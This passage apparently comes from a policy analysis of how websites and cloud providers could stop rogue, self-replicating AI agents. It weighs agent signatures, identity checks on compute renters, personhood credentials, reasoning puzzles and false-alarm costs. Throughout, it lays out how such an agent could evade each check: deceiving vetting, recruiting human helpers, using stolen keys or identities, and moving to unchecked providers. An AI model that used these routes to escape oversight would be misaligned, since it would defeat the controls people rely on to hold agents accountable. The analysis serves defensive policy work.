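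*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, states that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether the agent is benign. It also acknowledges that an agent can abandon one address and set up another, because Meunier and Major designed the system for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A rogue agent could use the system without breaking any rule. One of the July 2026 agents registered a web domain, and a domain with a working web server is nearly all that an agent needs to publish a key.

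Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature, but Visa also vouches for the agent. Visa vets its AI partners through a process that its *Security and Trust* calls "Know Your Agent", and lists the keys of approved agents in a directory. An approved agent's signed messages tell a merchant whether the agent is browsing or paying, and whether its user already has an account there. The merchant can have Cloudflare check the messages. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Cloudflare looks up the key, confirms that the signature hasn't expired, rejects any message copied from an earlier visit, and verifies the signature.

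Visa can also link the purchase to a cardholder, whom a bank has normally identified. If an order is disputed, both the company that registered the agent and the person it was shopping for can therefore answer for it. A rogue agent has no such company or customer behind it, so it would have to pass Visa's vetting by deception, use an approved agent through a helper's account, or steal an approved agent's secret key. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its published list, but each website may keep accepting it until the site next refreshes its copy of the list.

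The signature also doesn't show what sent the request. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, point out that a human, a simple script and an autonomous agent can all hold the same credential. They propose a timed test that only a capable AI agent should pass, for websites that want to admit agents and keep out humans posing as them. A rogue agent would pass too, since the test measures ability and not whether anyone is responsible for the agent.

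### Agents that don't sign

Neither system forces an agent to identify itself. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major say a website can't infer anything from a missing one, not even whether the sender is a program. The website still has to rely on network reputation, device fingerprints and its other existing checks.

Signing could still help indirectly by leaving fewer unsigned agents to examine. Suppose a website receives 1,000 honest agents and one rogue agent. If none of them sign, one unsigned agent in 1,001 is rogue. If 99% of the honest agents sign, one unsigned agent in 11 is rogue, and the website could reasonably ask every unsigned agent for more evidence. Cloudflare plans to let merchants admit agents registered with Visa or Mastercard while blocking most other automated traffic. But this approach works only if bot detection can tell unsigned agents from humans,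 and the July agents were quite good at passing as people.

### Identity checks on customers who rent computers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of any customer renting more than a threshold amount of advanced computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Governments would adjust the threshold as technology changed. Egan and Heim wanted to help governments see who was training the most powerful models, and to close a gap that let foreign companies rent chips that export controls stopped them from buying.

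A compute threshold meant for training would almost always miss a replicating agent. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations as its main threshold for reporting a model. An H100 GPU performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so a copy running on two of them would take about 1,600 years to reach the threshold. A thousand such copies together would still take more than a year and a half, and they could spread their rentals over many companies.

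To catch the first few copies, the check would have to cover customers who rent one or two GPUs, including students and small businesses. Checking a live face and official records would probably stop an agent with an invented identity, but not one with a human helper.

The US Commerce Department proposed broader checks in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers, including those on free trials. They would also have had to collect details such as payment methods and IP addresses, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Companies could have applied for an exemption if they ran an approved programme to deter abuse.

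This proposal had no minimum rental size, which makes it better suited to dealing with rogue agents than a training threshold. Its weakness is that it required verification only for foreigners. Companies would have had to work out who was foreign, and an agent with a stolen American identity would have tried to pass as a domestic customer to avoid verification.

The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that was the basis for the rule's reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an older order, from January 2021, which he did not revoke at that time, but the checks appear never to have become binding.

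A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates the chips instead. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This gives operators a reason to identify their large customers, since they can hardly know otherwise whether they need a licence. But a rogue agent renting two GPUs under a European name would not look like a Chinese company buying significant computing power, so the rule would give the operator no reason to check it.

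None of these schemes affects an agent that uses lent or stolen access. They would also do little about agents that use hosted models, unless the checks covered ordinary servers and model access as well.

### Credentials that prove someone is a person

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, would confirm that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, for instance by meeting them face to face. The person could then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. The credential would produce a different pseudonym for each website, so that websites and issuers could not combine their records to track someone across websites. The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could not turn up in person or break modern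 cryptography.

The limit of one credential per person from each issuer matters most for a replicating agent. Suppose a cloud company accepts credentials from five issuers and allows one account per credential. A helper with all five credentials could open five accounts for an agent, so 100 accounts would need at least 20 helpers. The company would also see the same pseudonym if someone reused a banned credential, so a ban would last. The agent's growth would then depend on how fast it could recruit people, and recruiting is probably much slower than filling in forms.

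Adler and colleagues recognise that people may still sell, lend or lose their credentials, and suggest making credentials expire or asking holders to prove themselves again. The price of a credential would depend on what its owner gives up by selling it. Someone who uses a cloud company for work would not want to risk a ban there, but most people have never rented a server and would lose nothing by letting someone else use their one chance to rent one. A credential would still probably cost much more than an American phone verification, which costs 26 cents, because each seller has so few to offer.

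The proposal also lets people vouch for agents that act on their behalf. This would suit websites that want to admit agents, but a valid credential would then show only that a person was behind the account at some point.

Privacy limits how much a ban can achieve. If websites can't link a person's pseudonyms, a cloud company that bans a rogue agent's helper can't warn the next company the helper tries. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare describes this conflict as a trilemma, in which a system for limiting use can be only two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable. Web Bot Auth gives up anonymity. Personhood credentials keep anonymity and hold users accountable at each website, but they depend on a few trusted issuers. Cloudflare is also working with the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox on PACT, a system that uses tokens to vouch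 for visitors without identifying them. TechSpot (2026) compares a PACT token to a reusable CAPTCHA result that addresses whether the traffic is welcome, not simply whether the visitor is human.

### Puzzles that cost money to solve

A website that can't identify agents could instead require them to use computing power for each attempt. In proof-of-work, a long-standing version of this idea, the visitor's machine has to complete a calculation that is slow to do and quick to check. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* that proof-of-work no longer suits this purpose, because attackers with GPUs or networks of hijacked computers can do the calculations cheaply.

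One proposed check is a word puzzle that makes a language model reason at length. Each clue points to a term from some field of knowledge, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. The website prepares the puzzles in advance and only has to compare one word with the stored answer. Solving a puzzle took reasoning models an average of 6.4 times as many tokens as writing it. The highest ratio was 9.2.

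Agents got past the puzzles in all ten attempts in each set-up, in average times ranging from 17 seconds to just under five minutes. Of ten human volunteers, two got past them without the internet and six with it, after about 11 minutes. A website using these puzzles would therefore have to offer people another way in, such as logging in to an existing account, and a rogue agent would look for that route too.

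Kumar and colleagues designed the puzzles to slow down agents that send huge numbers of requests, and the puzzles suit that purpose better than sign-up. The solution that used the most tokens took about 46,000, which would cost 46 cents at an illustrative $10 per million tokens. An agent that applies for an account every two days would pay 23 cents a day, far less than the rent on even one GPU. Raising the cost of an attempt to $20 would take more than 40 such puzzles, and an agent using stolen model access wouldn't pay for the tokens.

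The website could easily pay more in total than the agent. It spends less on any one puzzle, by a factor of 9.2, but it pays for every applicant, while the agent pays only for itself. Writing a puzzle took about 4,900 tokens, so a new one for each of a million applicants would cost $49,000 at the same price per token. Kumar and colleagues say that the cost is a problem for small providers and that the method increases energy use on both sides.

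### A million sign-ups

Stricter checks also flag honest customers, and rogue agents are presumably rare enough that most flags would be false. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 sign-ups, 100 of them from rogue agents, and its check catches 95% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 agents and 9,999 honest customers, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, staff would need nearly 1,700 hours to review them all.

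The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Check | Rogue agents caught | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 of 100 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Two independent checks at 95% and 1%, and a flag needs both | 90 of 100 | 100 | 47% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%, but 10,000 sign-ups are rogue | 9,500 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 49% |

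Combining two checks is less attractive than it looks because real checks are rarely independent. A traveller with a foreign card, a new phone number and a connection through a privacy service may fail both for the same reasons, so the combined checks would flag more than 100 honest customers.

The number of customers a company loses depends as much on what it does after the first check flags people as on how many it flags. If it refuses everyone flagged, it loses 9,999 customers. If it asks them for a live face check instead, it loses far fewer. It would turn away up to 50 honest people at the rejection rate of one system in the US government's tests, and about 600 at the rate of another. Others would give up because they had no suitable document or didn't want to show their face.

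A company may not need such a strict check to stop agents from spreading. In the model's example of a growing population, each account produced 1.5 successors. Blocking just over a third of the sign-ups that would otherwise succeed lowers that to below one, and a check that catches 80% lowers it to 0.3. The company could therefore choose the setting with a tenth of the false alarms and still stop the growth. But this holds only if the other companies where the agent might apply do something similar, and if the agent doesn't learn which of its habits set off the check.

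### Who bears the cost

Privacy is the most widely applicable objection to stronger checks. Companies that check identity documents have to handle copies of them, which attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Such breaches could also supply rogue agents with real people's documents. Companies can reduce the risk by deleting the images after the check or by accepting credentials that reveal no name, but they would then have less information to give investigators if a customer turned out to be an agent.

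The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no identity documents. Requiring identification for an email address would shut many of them out of ordinary life online. Requiring it only for GPU rentals would affect far fewer, which is a good argument for placing the strictest checks on computing power. Issuers could also accept other evidence, such as a statement from someone who knows the applicant, but an agent's helpers could supply that too.

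Small firms would find the checks harder to afford than Google or Amazon would, because much of the cost of a compliance programme is the same however few customers a firm has. They could buy the checks from a specialist. Kumar and colleagues expect large companies to supply puzzles this way, much as websites already use Google's reCAPTCHA. A handful of companies would then decide which people and agents can use much of the web. A government could exempt small hosts instead, but a rogue agent could then apply to them for an account.

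The same problem arises between countries. If American and European cloud companies identified every customer who rented a GPU, an agent could apply to a provider somewhere else. It would still have fewer sellers to choose from, probably higher prices and more of its accounts in one place. Governments can also pressure foreign data centres through the supply of chips, as the November 2026 rule does, but they can't easily use licences to recover chips that are already abroad.
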